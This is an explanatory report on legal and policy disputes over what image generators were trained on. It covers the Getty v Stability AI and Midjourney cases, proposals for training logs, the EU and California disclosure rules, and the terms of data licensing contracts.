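# Training logs and data licences in disputes over what creative AI was trained on

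## Where image generators get their training data and why it is disputed

Text-to-image generators turn written descriptions into pictures. Two of the best known are Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in 2022, and Midjourney, from a company of the same name. Related programs produce video and graphic design. Developers train these programs on very large numbers of existing pictures, many of which belong to photographers, illustrators, picture libraries and film studios who say they never agreed to this use. Some of these owners have been suing since early 2023. Their complaints focus on provenance, meaning where a training item came from, who made it, and on what terms the developer obtained it.

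### How an image generator is built

Image generators are trained on images paired with text that describes them, typically captions from the web pages where the images appeared. Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, have three main parts. The text encoder converts words into numbers that reflect their meaning. The autoencoder compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, called its latent representation, and can expand such a grid back into a full-size picture. The image-generating network sits between these two parts, and its behaviour depends on its weights, which are hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers.

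*Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*, by the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2025), reproduces a technical primer that both sides accepted in the London case. For each training image, the software adds a random amount of noise to the image's latent representation. The network receives the noisy version and the caption, and predicts the noise. Training aims to minimise the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z, t, c)‖², where ε is the added noise, z the noisy latent image, t the amount of noise, c the encoded caption, and ε_θ the network's prediction under its current weights θ. The software calculates which small change to each weight would have improved the prediction, adds up those changes over a batch of images, adjusts the weights and takes the next batch. One pass through all the images is an epoch, and the developer may run several. The trained program makes a new picture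 by starting from pure noise and removing the predicted noise step by step, guided by the user's text.

The developer of an image generator need not train every part of it. Stable Diffusion's model card, Stability's published description of the model, listed a fixed, pre-trained text encoder, as the law firm William Fry notes in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. A part that someone else trained and the developer builds in unchanged is called a frozen component, and the finished generator depends partly on the data used to train it. Training also happens in stages. Pre-training is the long first run over a huge general collection, and fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set, such as a company's product photographs or one illustrator's drawings. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, by Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, describes a supply chain of eight stages between the original works and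 the finished output. Some models in that chain take months and millions of dollars to train, while others take a weekend. Different companies can handle different stages, so the firm whose name is on a design tool may not have chosen most of the pictures used to train it.

Nobody can read the list of training images off the finished weights, because in the procedure described above each image only slightly changes numbers that every other image also changes. The primer describes a single image as having a limited effect, in competition with the rest of its batch, and later batches keep changing the same weights. The result is one file of numbers with no entry for any particular image. The file is also far smaller than the training data. Thomas Brox, an expert witness whose evidence on this went unchallenged, compared the 3.44 gigabytes of weights in the early versions of Stable Diffusion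 with the roughly 220 terabytes of LAION-5B, the dataset from which Stability drew. The dataset is about 64,000 times larger. Stability trained on subsets of it, so the real ratio is smaller, but even a tenth of the five billion images would leave only about seven bytes of weights per image.

*Pixels at Dawn* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, reports that the experts in the case agreed that a model can sometimes produce an image derived partly or wholly from a training image, possibly because it has memorised it. This is more likely when the dataset contains many copies of the image. If it contains thousands of copies of a film poster, for example, training adjusts the model's weights on that poster thousands of times per epoch. A near-perfect copy of a distinctive picture is therefore good evidence that the picture was in the training data. However, an illustrator whose drawing would have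 appeared only once cannot tell whether it was used from the model's failure to reproduce it.

### From LAION-5B to the present

The early open models were trained on datasets that other people had scraped from the web, using software to collect material automatically from public pages. LAION, a German non-profit, compiled the most important of these, LAION-5B, which lists the addresses of images but does not contain the images themselves. William Fry describes it as nearly six billion image addresses, while PPC Land's *High Court rules Stable Diffusion training does not infringe copyright* counts over five billion pairs of image and text. Anyone training on it had to download the pictures from the sites that hosted them. Stability trained versions 1 and 2 of Stable Diffusion, and the later SDXL, on subsets of this list, according to *Getty Images v Stability AI* on the law blog TechnoLlama.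 Because LAION had published the list and Stability had named it, an owner could search it for addresses on their own website. Stability accepted from the start of the London case that the list included addresses on Getty's sites.

Developers now vary widely in what they disclose. Lee and colleagues distinguish open models, whose makers release both the weights and information about the training data, from those released with only the weights and from closed models, released with neither. Midjourney replied to the film studios that its tool, like any artist, uses patterns and techniques learned from training materials, as Bloomberg Law reports in *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*. That reply describes a method but gives owners little information about sources. Getty advertises its own generator as "commercially safe" because it trained the tool only on licensed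 data, according to Emily Gould (2026) in *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*. The EU's AI Act now requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a short description of their training content, called the public summary, but the UK has no comparable law.

### Three questions in a provenance dispute

An owner who suspects that a developer trained on their work may have three questions that need separate answers: whether the developer used the work, whether it had permission from the owner or the law, and who gets paid.

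Gould cites surveys by DACS, a British society that collects royalties for visual artists, in which 96 per cent of artists had given no permission for AI training and nearly two-thirds did not know whether anyone had used their work for it. The 96 per cent figure does not show that developers trained on those artists' pictures or were legally required to ask. A statute may allow some copying for data mining, and US courts are still deciding when training counts as fair use. In September 2026 an appeals court ruled against the legal research company Ross Intelligence, as MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026).

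A licence fee goes first to whoever signed the licence, which may be a picture library rather than the photographer. Gould finds that image deals so far, such as those the library Shutterstock made with Nvidia, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, mostly benefit large businesses, while the median British visual artist earned £12,500 in 2024. A fee can also be for a use other than training. In June 2026 Getty licensed its pictures to OpenAI for display in ChatGPT's search results, without the right to train on them.

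### The visual-art lawsuits in late 2026

Getty Images v. Stability AI, in the UK, is the visual case that has gone furthest. Getty began it on 16 January 2023, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, alleging that Stability had scraped millions of its photographs. Another firm's briefing, Milbank's *Getty v Stability AI*, reports that Stability admitted training on at least some of them, which doesn't establish how many. The main dispute was over where the training took place, because UK copyright covers only acts in the UK. Stability maintained that the copying and training had happened on computers elsewhere.

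Getty pursued the training claim through the trial and dropped it in closing submissions, although several accounts place this early in the trial. Getty said in a letter of 20 June 2025 that the decision reflected the oral evidence. When the judge, Joanna Smith, settled the final order in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), she wanted it to show that Getty had fought the claim to the end and then abandoned it, so that nobody could later suggest the court had decided it. PPC Land's headline that the court cleared Stable Diffusion's training is therefore wrong. The case leaves open whether training on Getty's photographs without permission would have been lawful in the UK.

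On 4 November 2025, the judge ruled on a narrower claim about the finished model. UK law forbids knowingly importing an "infringing copy" of a work, and an article from abroad counts as one if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the model's weights were such an article. Smith accepted that an article could be intangible, but held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy of the work, and that the weights never had (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). Getty had not claimed that the model had memorised any particular photograph. It won only a limited trade mark point, because older versions of the model had produced a few pictures with imitation watermarks. These watermarks also suggest that the training data included watermarked pictures, since the model could hardly have learned the mark any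 other way, but they do not identify which ones.

Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, finding that the question of the weights was novel and that the appeal had a real prospect of success. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. In a case that the collecting society GEMA brought against the song generator Suno, however, a Munich court held that a model contains copies of the original songs if users can extract them, and compared the model to a compressed MP3 file. The Freelance, in *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), calls this a direct contradiction of the London ruling. The rulings perhaps conflict less than that, since GEMA had evidence of memorised works and Getty offered none.

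The same issue arises in Andersen v. Stability AI, the first copyright suit against generative AI companies. Sarah Andersen and other visual artists are suing Stability, Midjourney, Runway and the art-sharing site DeviantArt in California, on behalf of a proposed class of artists. *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a case summary by the law firm BakerHostetler, lists claims including direct and induced copyright infringement and false endorsement. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick found two of the artists' theories plausible enough to proceed: that the model is itself an infringing copy, and that distributing it amounts to distributing their works. New York University's law journal JIPEL reports that he said both depend on whether the works exist in some form inside the system, and left that question for the next stage. He has since moved the summary judgment hearing, where he could decide claims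 without a trial, from November 2026 to 17 February 2027, according to *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies* (2026), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a law professor's litigation tracker.

Getty has a second suit in California, where the location of the training may be less of an obstacle. It accuses Stability of copying more than 12 million photographs. In April 2026 Judge Trina Thompson let most of the case go ahead, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026). She scheduled the trial for January 2028, according to *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025).

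The film studios have challenged Midjourney over the images it produces. Disney and Universal sued in June 2025, Warner Bros. followed in September, and a judge joined the two cases that November, as *Judge Kronstadt consolidates Disney and Warner Brothers' suit v. Midjourney* (2025) records. The studios allege that Midjourney trained on publicly available images and lets users make pictures of Yoda, Bart Simpson or Superman on request. The phrase "publicly available" does not specify the terms on which anyone could copy the images. When Midjourney produces a recognisable Yoda, it is easy to argue that it was trained on pictures of Yoda. Few illustrators have a character that famous, and TechnoLlama's verdict on claims of this kind is "Good news if you're Disney, bad news for almost everyone else."

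Midjourney answers that it cannot police tens of millions of users and relies on notices from copyright owners. It also wants the studios to reveal how they use AI. A judge refused that request in June 2026, and The Art Newspaper (2026) reported that the company had asked for a review. In July, according to Mealey's' *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026), Midjourney asked the court to throw out the claim that it contributes to its users' infringement. The studios opposed this in August, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026). The two sides were also due to finish private mediation that month.

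Evox Productions, which photographs cars, has brought a suit closer to Getty's. Its complaint alleges that Stability, Runway and DeviantArt trained on at least 100,000 of its pictures without permission, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. Different photographs of the same car look much alike, so Evox probably cannot make its case from outputs, as the studios can, and needs evidence of what the developers downloaded.

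One proposed remedy is the training log, which records the data that went into a model, item by item or step by step, so that the owner of a picture could check whether a developer had used it. The other is the training licence, a contract that expressly permits the use of works to train a generative model and can set what the owner earns from that use. The main objection to making either compulsory is that developers would bear heavy costs for records that outsiders cannot easily verify and for permissions that copyright law may not require.

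## The case for training logs and public disclosure

People use the phrase "transparent training log" for at least four kinds of record, which differ in how much detail they contain and who can read them.

An internal asset record is the most detailed kind of record. For every picture, the developer notes where it came from, on what terms, and what happened to it before training. The company's own staff can read it, and a court might too. A bill of materials, which in manufacturing is a product's parts list, describes a whole model. For an image generator, it would name each dataset, fine-tuning set and frozen component, such as a text encoder, with its version and licence. A searchable list of works is open to the public, so an illustrator could enter a name, a web address or a picture and see whether the developer used their work. LAION-5B came close, because anyone could search its addresses.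 However, Stability trained on subsets of it, so a match did not prove that a particular model was trained on the picture. A public summary describes the training data in general terms and names some of its larger sources.

Most arguments for disclosure are about individual works, and people can answer questions about those only with an asset record or a searchable list. The EU and California have passed laws that require only a public summary.

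### A record for one picture

Suppose an illustrator, Nina Harrow, suspects that a company trained its image generator on her drawing of a harbour. Harrow, the company and the asset record below are fictional.

| Field | Entry | Dispute it would help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | IMG-0048213377 | Which file the two sides are arguing about, if several copies of the drawing are online |
| Fingerprint | One code for the exact file and one for the picture's general appearance | Whether the file is Harrow's drawing, even under another name or at another size |
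| Source | Harrow's own portfolio site | Whether the developer took the drawing from her, from a picture library or from a site with no right to host it |
| Licence | None; developer relies on the EU exception for text and data mining and found no rights reservation | Whether the developer had permission or believes it needed none |
| Date | Downloaded 14 March 2025 | Whether Harrow had already opted out, or whether a licence was in force |
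| Processing | Resized; signature cropped; caption "harbour at dusk, by Nina Harrow" kept | Whether the developer removed her credit, and whether the model could have learned to link her name to her style |
| Training run | Pre-training run 7, three epochs, data centre in Oregon | Whether the developer trained on the drawing or only stored it, and which country's law applies |

A fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from a file. Identical files have identical exact fingerprints, but changing a single pixel changes the whole code. If Harrow's website had compressed the copy that the developer downloaded, her original would no longer match it. A perceptual fingerprint encodes the rough pattern of light and dark, so a compressed or resized copy has nearly the same code, although two different pictures occasionally match too.

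The training-run field would have mattered for Getty's training claim in London, which depended on whether Stability had trained its model in the UK. The licence field needs more caution because it records the developer's view of its legal position, and a court could still decide that the data mining exception did not apply. If the record is genuine, it shows that the developer used the drawing, and it narrows the argument about permission. If the record were missing, Harrow could conclude that the developer had not used the drawing only if she knew that the log was complete. Designers of cryptographic logs are trying to solve this problem.

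### Why advocates want disclosure

Advocates first argue that disclosure would help creators enforce their rights. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, creators can't act against an infringement they don't know about. Most artists in the DACS surveys did not know whether anyone had trained AI on their work. A film studio can look for evidence by prompting a generator for a character such as Yoda, but few illustrators have work recognisable enough for this test. Disclosure would therefore help lesser-known artists most.

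Knowing that a work was used for training does not guarantee a remedy, though. Stability admitted training on at least some of Getty's photographs, and Getty still dropped its UK training claim. An asset record might have shown how many photographs Stability used and where it trained on them, but it could not have changed where UK copyright law applies.

Advocates also expect disclosure to lead to licensing. *Protect creators' rights*, Phelan's 2026 petition to the UK Parliament, asks for a legal duty to disclose copyrighted training works in enough detail for creators to find their own, enforce their rights, negotiate licences and get paid. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the UK government partly agrees, regarding transparency about training inputs as a prerequisite for both enforcement and a working licensing market.

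Calling disclosure a "prerequisite" for licensing seems too strong for the large picture libraries. Shutterstock made deals with AI companies before any law required them to disclose their training data, because it had a large, organised archive that they wanted. An illustrator whose drawings are already on the open web has much less to offer a buyer. A developer has little reason to pay her unless she can show that it used her work, so the claim is more convincing for individual artists.

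Another argument for requiring disclosure is that developers became more secretive about their training data as lawsuits increased. Stability named LAION-5B as its source, and by early 2023 Getty and a group of artists were suing. Other developers could see the risk of being open. That may explain the secrecy, but the timing doesn't prove it, because developers also want to keep their methods from competitors. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, argues that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). On either explanation, a company that discloses its data when its rivals don't puts itself at a disadvantage, which is a reason to require all developers to disclose by law.

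Going to court does not always produce a reliable list either. In a Californian copyright case, Meta disclosed only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, as training material. In September 2026 the judge told Meta's lawyer that the likelihood of its having used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", Law360 reported in *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. If Meta had kept a log while it collected the data, that log might have settled how many issues it used, provided the other side had reason to trust it.

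Supporters of disclosure need different kinds of information. The Writers' Guild of Great Britain's *Writers and AI* campaign promotes Phelan's petition, which is about individual works. The non-profit Mozilla and the think tank Open Future proposed their own template for the EU summary in 2024. A group of AI researchers and two policy organisations argued in a US court brief that nobody can properly assess a generative model without basic information about its training data. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) quotes their list of what secrecy can hide, which includes personal information, copyrighted or illegal material, and "benchmark contamination", where a model has trained on questions later used to test it. A good description of each dataset would greatly help a researcher looking for these problems, but it would not show Harrow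 whether her drawing was in any of the datasets.

Artists seem to favour disclosure. Lovato and colleagues surveyed 459 artists for *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (2024), and a majority believed that the makers of AI models should disclose the art they train on. That leaves open how much detail artists would accept as sufficient, and the new laws are weakest on this point.

### The EU's public summary

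The AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of the content used to train general-purpose models on the EU market, including open-source models and any image or video generators that count as general-purpose. The summary must be "sufficiently detailed", and companies must complete the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

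The duty took effect on 2 August 2025. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duty began, so a generator released in 2024 may still have no summary. If recovering information about an older model is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, the company may leave gaps but must state and justify them. This concession suggests the Commission expected some developers to lack good records, which supports the argument for logging data as it is collected.

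#### General information

On the form, the company first names its model and any general-purpose model it modified to make the new one. A company that becomes the provider of a new model by fine-tuning someone else's generator describes only the data it added. The form has no separate field for a frozen component.

The company then gives the amount of each type of data within very broad ranges. For images, the choices are under 1 million, 1 million to 1 billion, and over 1 billion. A company with 2 million images would tick the same box as one with 900 million. The company must also describe the kinds of image in general terms, such as photography or visual art, and give the month in which it last acquired data.

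#### Public datasets

Companies must name and link to every "large" public dataset they used. A public dataset is a free, downloadable collection that someone else compiled. It is large if it makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public data of one type that the company used, measured after filtering. If a company used public datasets with 2 billion images in total, it would have to name any that supplied more than 60 million, and could describe the smaller ones in general terms. A company that drew equally on 34 public datasets would not have to name any of them, since each would supply slightly less than 3 per cent. However, the rules forbid splitting up a dataset to get below the threshold.

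This is probably the most useful field for artists. If a dataset named in the summary is still online, Harrow can search it for her drawing. A developer that used only part of the dataset must indicate how it chose that part, but need not say which pictures it kept.

#### Crawled websites

A crawler is a program that automatically visits web pages and copies their content. Companies that use one must give its name and purpose, when it collected content, and the types of website it visited. They must also describe how it behaved, including whether it respected paywalls and robots.txt, a file that sets out which parts of a website crawlers may visit.

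Companies must list the top 10 per cent of the domain names they scraped, ranked by the amount of content they took from each. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 names, whichever is lower. If a large developer and a small one had each scraped 500,000 domains, the large one would list 50,000 and the small one 1,000.

Ranking domains by size works against individual artists. Harrow's site might hold 200 drawings, so it would probably rank far below a picture library or a social network. If she posted her work on a large hosting platform, the platform might well appear, but the list would not show whose pictures the developer had taken from it. The list also leaves out websites whose content reached the developer through a ready-made public collection such as Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Those collections belong under public datasets, where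 companies need not list the sites inside them.

The Commission recommends that companies tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped protected content from a domain missing from the list. This is voluntary.

#### Licensed and private data

The form requires the least detail about licensed data. A company states whether it has made commercial licensing agreements with rightsholders or their representatives, and ticks the types of content covered. It does not have to name the licensors, give the number of works or describe the terms.

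The Commission reasons that the rightsholders are parties to the agreements and so already know about them. That works for Getty or Shutterstock, but it is less convincing for a photographer whose pictures reached the developer through a library, because the library may have signed on the photographer's behalf. Such a photographer could read the summary and learn only that the developer had licensed some images from an unnamed source.

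Companies disclose slightly more about private datasets that they obtained without a licence from rightsholders, for example from a data broker. They must list the main datasets if it is already publicly known that they used them, and otherwise describe the content in general terms.

#### User data and synthetic data

Companies must state whether they trained on users' interactions with the model and whether they used data from their other products. If they used such data, they must describe the products it came from. An illustrator who had posted work on a social network could learn that the network's owner trained on users' uploads, but not whether hers were among them.

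For synthetic data, which is training material made by another AI model, companies must name any general-purpose model they used that is on the market and link to its summary if there is one. For other models, including their own unreleased ones, they must describe the training data if they know it and if rightsholders need the information. This matters because a developer could train a new generator entirely on pictures from an older one, which may have learned from scraped art. Harrow would have to follow the links back to the original human-made pictures, and might find only a general description of them.

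#### What the summary leaves out

In the final part of the form, companies must describe the steps they took to respect opt-outs from text and data mining, but they do not have to list the owners who opted out or the works they excluded for that reason.

The form does not require a list of works. The Commission reasons that the Act asks for a summary, which should be "generally comprehensive" and not "technically detailed", and that companies have trade secrets to protect. The AI Office can check that a company has completed the form correctly, but it will not investigate whether a particular work was in the training data. The Commission calls the form a "common minimal baseline", and companies may publish more.

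### California's AB 2013

California's training data law, AB 2013, set its first deadline for 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released to Californians since the start of 2022, including free ones, and to companies that substantially modify someone else's system. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), the law exempts some security, aviation and defence systems but has no minimum company size.

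Developers must publish a "high-level summary" covering 12 topics, most of which appear in Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026). The topics include the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain personal information. Developers must also say when the data was collected, whether they used synthetic data, and whether the datasets include copyrighted material or are entirely in the public domain. Almost any collection of recent pictures from the web includes copyrighted material, so disclosing that it does adds very little. The owner of a dataset also may not own the pictures in it.

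An earlier draft of AB 2013 required a description of each dataset. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup explains that legislators replaced this with the high-level summary because they recognised that a developer's choice of data might be valuable to competitors. The law does not settle whether developers can now list their sources without showing who supplied which dataset. The firm considers such a collective summary arguably contrary to the law's purpose and wording. AB 2013 also contains no penalties, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

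xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and to give up trade secrets without compensation. It also calls the law too vague. Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction in March 2026. On the early evidence, he treated the disclosures as commercial speech, which US states can regulate more freely than political speech, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that the company had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

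The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, but legal experts worry that the ruling could weaken other disclosure laws too, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

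California's defence of its disclosure law shows that the law falls far short of what artists want. According to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told the court that the summaries help consumers choose between AI models. His lawyers add that the law requires only high-level descriptions, and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. That defence would be harder to make for a law that demanded more detail, so even a clear win for California would not establish that a state can require a searchable list of works. Californian legislators have also considered AB 412, a bill that would let copyright owners ask developers about their own works.

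### The TRAIN Act

The Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act, a bill in the US Congress, would give copyright owners access to more detailed records without making them public. An owner who believed in good faith that a developer had trained on their work could request a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information. The clerk of a federal district court would issue it, according to LexBlog. The sponsors modelled this on the existing legal process for internet piracy, according to *Dean, Moran Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Creators from Unauthorized AI Training*, from the Office of Congresswoman Madeleine Dean.

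The TRAIN Act is closer to what Harrow needs than either public summary, because she could ask about her own drawing. She would still need some basis for her good-faith belief, which a public summary might supply, for example by naming the platform that hosted her portfolio. The subpoena would also be of limited use if the developer's internal logs did not identify individual pictures.

The current Senate version dates from July 2025. Representatives Madeleine Dean, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the first House version on 22 January 2026. Robertson (2026) writes in *AI transparency bill TRAIN Act introduced in US House* that the proposal had languished in the Senate until then. Both versions were still on Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) in August. If Congress does not pass them before a new Congress begins in January 2027, they will lapse and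 the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### The UK's position in late 2026

UK law does not require developers to disclose the copyright works they train on. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) considered whether to change this. According to the law firm Wiggin, the creative industries wanted mandatory standards, while technology companies preferred voluntary, less detailed disclosure. The government chose to first develop best practice with industry and experts, which would then inform any later legislation. Earlier that month, a House of Lords committee had recommended a mandatory transparency framework, according to LexBlog.

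Phelan's petition passed the 10,000 signatures that oblige the government to respond, and the government replied on 27 August 2026. It agreed that greater transparency can help owners assert their rights. It said it was considering what information creators would find useful and what developers could reasonably provide, as part of a wider review of how creators control their work online. It left open the possibility of a statutory duty, provided any requirement was "workable and proportionate".

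The government had also reorganised its departments, and in October it was still unclear which one was in charge of AI and copyright policy. On 13 October, the committee chair Caroline Dinenage wrote to the creative industries minister to ask who was now responsible and when the government would publish its review (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

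## The case for licensed training data

Stock photo libraries already license their images. They either own the images or distribute them for contributors in return for a share of the revenue, as the legal guide Chambers' *Trade Marks & Copyright 2026* (2026) explains. A training licence lets buyers pay for one more use. Supporters say these licences let creators agree to training and earn something from it, and let businesses publish generated pictures with less fear of a lawsuit.

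### Why supporters want licensing

Ed Newton-Rex, a computer scientist, resigned from Stability AI because it trained on copyrighted work without artists' permission. He then founded Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies models whose makers licensed their data. In Scientific American's *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*, he points out that generative AI companies need chips, skilled staff and training data. They spend millions on the first two, and he sees no justification for taking the data for free.

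The comparison with buying a chip is inexact because a chip's buyer keeps others from using it, while an illustrator whose drawing is copied still has the drawing. The argument for licensing therefore depends on whether she has a right to refuse, and Stability maintains that under US fair use law she doesn't. Supporters of licensing answer that she does lose something, because unpaid scraping bypasses what the Chambers guide calls a "crucial emerging licensing market".

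The Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025), a web page that the American association was still updating in October 2026, lists existing deals as evidence of "robust and expanding licensing markets". The list could matter in court because US judges deciding fair use consider whether the copying harms the market for a work. The list shows that large copyright owners can sell training rights, but it is weaker evidence that a developer could find and pay everyone with a picture on the open web.

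Some companies have made licensing a selling point. Adobe says it trains Firefly, its family of generative models, on licensed pictures and works whose copyright has expired, and does not mine the web. In *Generate new AI images or modify our creative imagery*, Getty Images promises customers a training set not "polluted by web‑scraped or public domain data". Bria, an Israeli company with more than 30 data partners, compares its business to Spotify, which offered listeners a better product than piracy and paid musicians. Bria also says that every item it trains on carries an identifier linking it to its source, creator and licence terms. A company that pays for each picture has a commercial reason to keep this kind of asset record.

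### What a training licence contains

Permission to train on a photograph may depend on two contracts. The photographer signs a contributor agreement with an image library, and the library sells a training licence to a developer. Adobe owns both a library, Adobe Stock, and a generator, so it relies on the contributor agreement alone.

The grant clause sets out what the developer may do with the licensed works. *Generative AI Contracting in the Media Industry* (Lebowitz and Lewis, 2024), a guide for media companies, advises developers to obtain the right to train models, fine-tune existing ones, use the works as prompts and build new datasets from them. It advises owners to define the grant precisely and forbid models that compete with them. A film company, for example, might license its scripts to train a model that predicts box-office revenue but not one that writes scripts. A picture library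 has a harder choice, because almost any general image generator competes with its pictures.

The word "training" may also cover more than an artist expects. Shutterstock sells datasets to companies that build self-driving cars, visual search tools and image generators, under a licence limited to training machine learning models. A photographer might agree to the use of their pictures for self-driving cars but not for image generators, so the artist's licence needs to state whether it covers generative models. It may also need to separate research from business use, as Shutterstock does by offering a research licence for experiments and a commercial one for later use.

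Lebowitz and Lewis say a licence typically lasts one to three years. That may limit how long a developer can train on the pictures without limiting how long it can sell the resulting model. Protege, which licenses video to AI companies, has persuaded developers to accept a fixed training period instead of permanent access, according to Luminate's *Protege Media Is Licensing Video to Train AI*. But developers can keep the weights of existing models. An owner who wants a tighter limit would have to specify which models or versions the licence covers and what happens to them when it ends.

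Licences also contain warranties, which are contractual promises, typically that the owner has the right to license the works and that they don't infringe anyone else's rights. Lebowitz and Lewis tell owners to exclude from these warranties things they don't control, such as a trademark in the background of a street scene. Under Adobe's contributor agreement (2024), photographers warrant that they own "all rights, title, and interest" in their pictures or have the rights they need to license them. If someone uploads Nina Harrow's harbour drawing as their own, Adobe has a claim against that person, but Harrow still hasn't licensed the drawing.

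Adobe's contributors must also indemnify Adobe and its users against claims "arising out of or related to" their works, which means covering the legal costs and damages. The clause sets no upper limit on what contributors owe, and Adobe can deduct the amount from their earnings.

Photographs of people need further permission. A model release is a person's signed agreement to the use of their likeness, and a property release covers certain distinctive property. Adobe's contributors warrant that they hold the necessary releases, except for some pictures that Adobe accepts for editorial use only. Shutterstock never gives dataset buyers the full releases, so they have to trust that the releases exist. Someone who signed a release in 2015 probably wasn't thinking about image generators. Lebowitz and Lewis suggest that owners ask the developer for an indemnity against privacy and publicity claims,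 which developers may resist because they cannot fully control what users generate.

An audit clause lets the data's owner check how the developer used it. *AI Intellectual Property and Transactions Digital Advertising Playbook* (2025), from the advertising trade body IAB, calls accurate records and audit rights "critical" when payment depends on the developer's revenue. In Terms.Law's *AI and data licensing*, a lawyer describes drafting a licence that let an image archive periodically inspect the developer's logged training inputs, in confidence. The archive's auditor could find only what the developer had logged, so the audit would miss a breach if an engineer reused the pictures in another model without recording it.

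When a licence ends, the developer may have to return or destroy its copies of the pictures. This doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on them, and the IAB considers the only way to remove what the model learned to be "by destroying the model altogether". The Terms.Law licence therefore set out three levels of response to removal requests, with who paid depending on the level: de-identification, suppressing the picture's influence, and full retraining. Adobe Stock's contributors have a weaker position. They can take pictures down, but licences they granted Adobe before the removal survive, and the agreement does not mention retraining.

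### What the customer's contract covers

A business that buys access to a generator contracts with the developer, not with the people whose pictures trained the model. Adobe's *Firefly Legal FAQs* (2024) explain "designed to be commercially safe" as an approach meant to reduce risks such as copyright infringement. Adobe's customer terms (2026), which took effect in April, disclaim "all warranties, express or implied, regarding the Output", so customers who want financial protection need an indemnity.

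Under those terms, only team and enterprise customers with a Creative Cloud Pro Plus or Creative Cloud Edition 4 plan qualify. If someone claims that an eligible Firefly picture directly infringes their copyright, trademark, publicity or privacy rights, Adobe will defend the case and pay the damages or an agreed settlement. Its liability is capped at US$10,000 per picture or claim. If a court awarded a photographer US$60,000, the customer might have to pay the remaining US$50,000.

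Adobe excludes claims that arise from changes to the picture, even those made in Adobe's own software. It also excludes claims that arise from combining the picture with other material, from the context in which the customer uses it, or from an uploaded image that would have infringed by itself. These exclusions matter because designers rarely publish a generated picture untouched. Suppose a café generates a background, retouches it in Photoshop and adds a logo. Adobe would not cover a dispute about the logo. It should still cover a claim about the original background, but Adobe and the café could disagree over whether the retouching created the resemblance to the claimant's work.

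Other customers can get more cover. Adobe's enterprise terms (2024) also cover patent claims, with a cap that depends on the customer's existing contract. Getty Images offers protection of up to $50,000 per generated image, with no cap for enterprise customers. Shutterstock (2023) lets enterprise customers have a person review a generated image before the company indemnifies it.

An indemnity is weak evidence that a developer licensed its data. Adobe, for example, sells cover for certain models made by other companies and offered in its apps. Adobe's *Creative Partner Model Supplemental Coverage* (2026) applies only to unmodified output and to formal legal proceedings, and it excludes claims over trademark use and output that the customer should have known was likely to infringe. The terms set no condition on how the partner trained its model. A seller might accept this risk because the training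 data is licensed, because it filters outputs, or because it expects few claims.

### Deals that do not license training

News reports describe several kinds of agreement as AI licensing, many of which do not permit training. For example, Getty Images' *Train Models with Licensed Data* offers datasets for training image and video generators and, as a separate product, the right to display Getty's pictures in another company's service.

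On 21 June, Getty Images (2026) announced a multi-year agreement that lets OpenAI display Getty's photographs alongside ChatGPT's answers but does not cover training. Gould points out that anyone who wants to reproduce a photograph still needs a licence from Getty. She adds that leaving training out protects Getty from improving a potential competitor's product, and PPC Land's *Getty Images signs display deal with OpenAI* (2026) gives the same interpretation.

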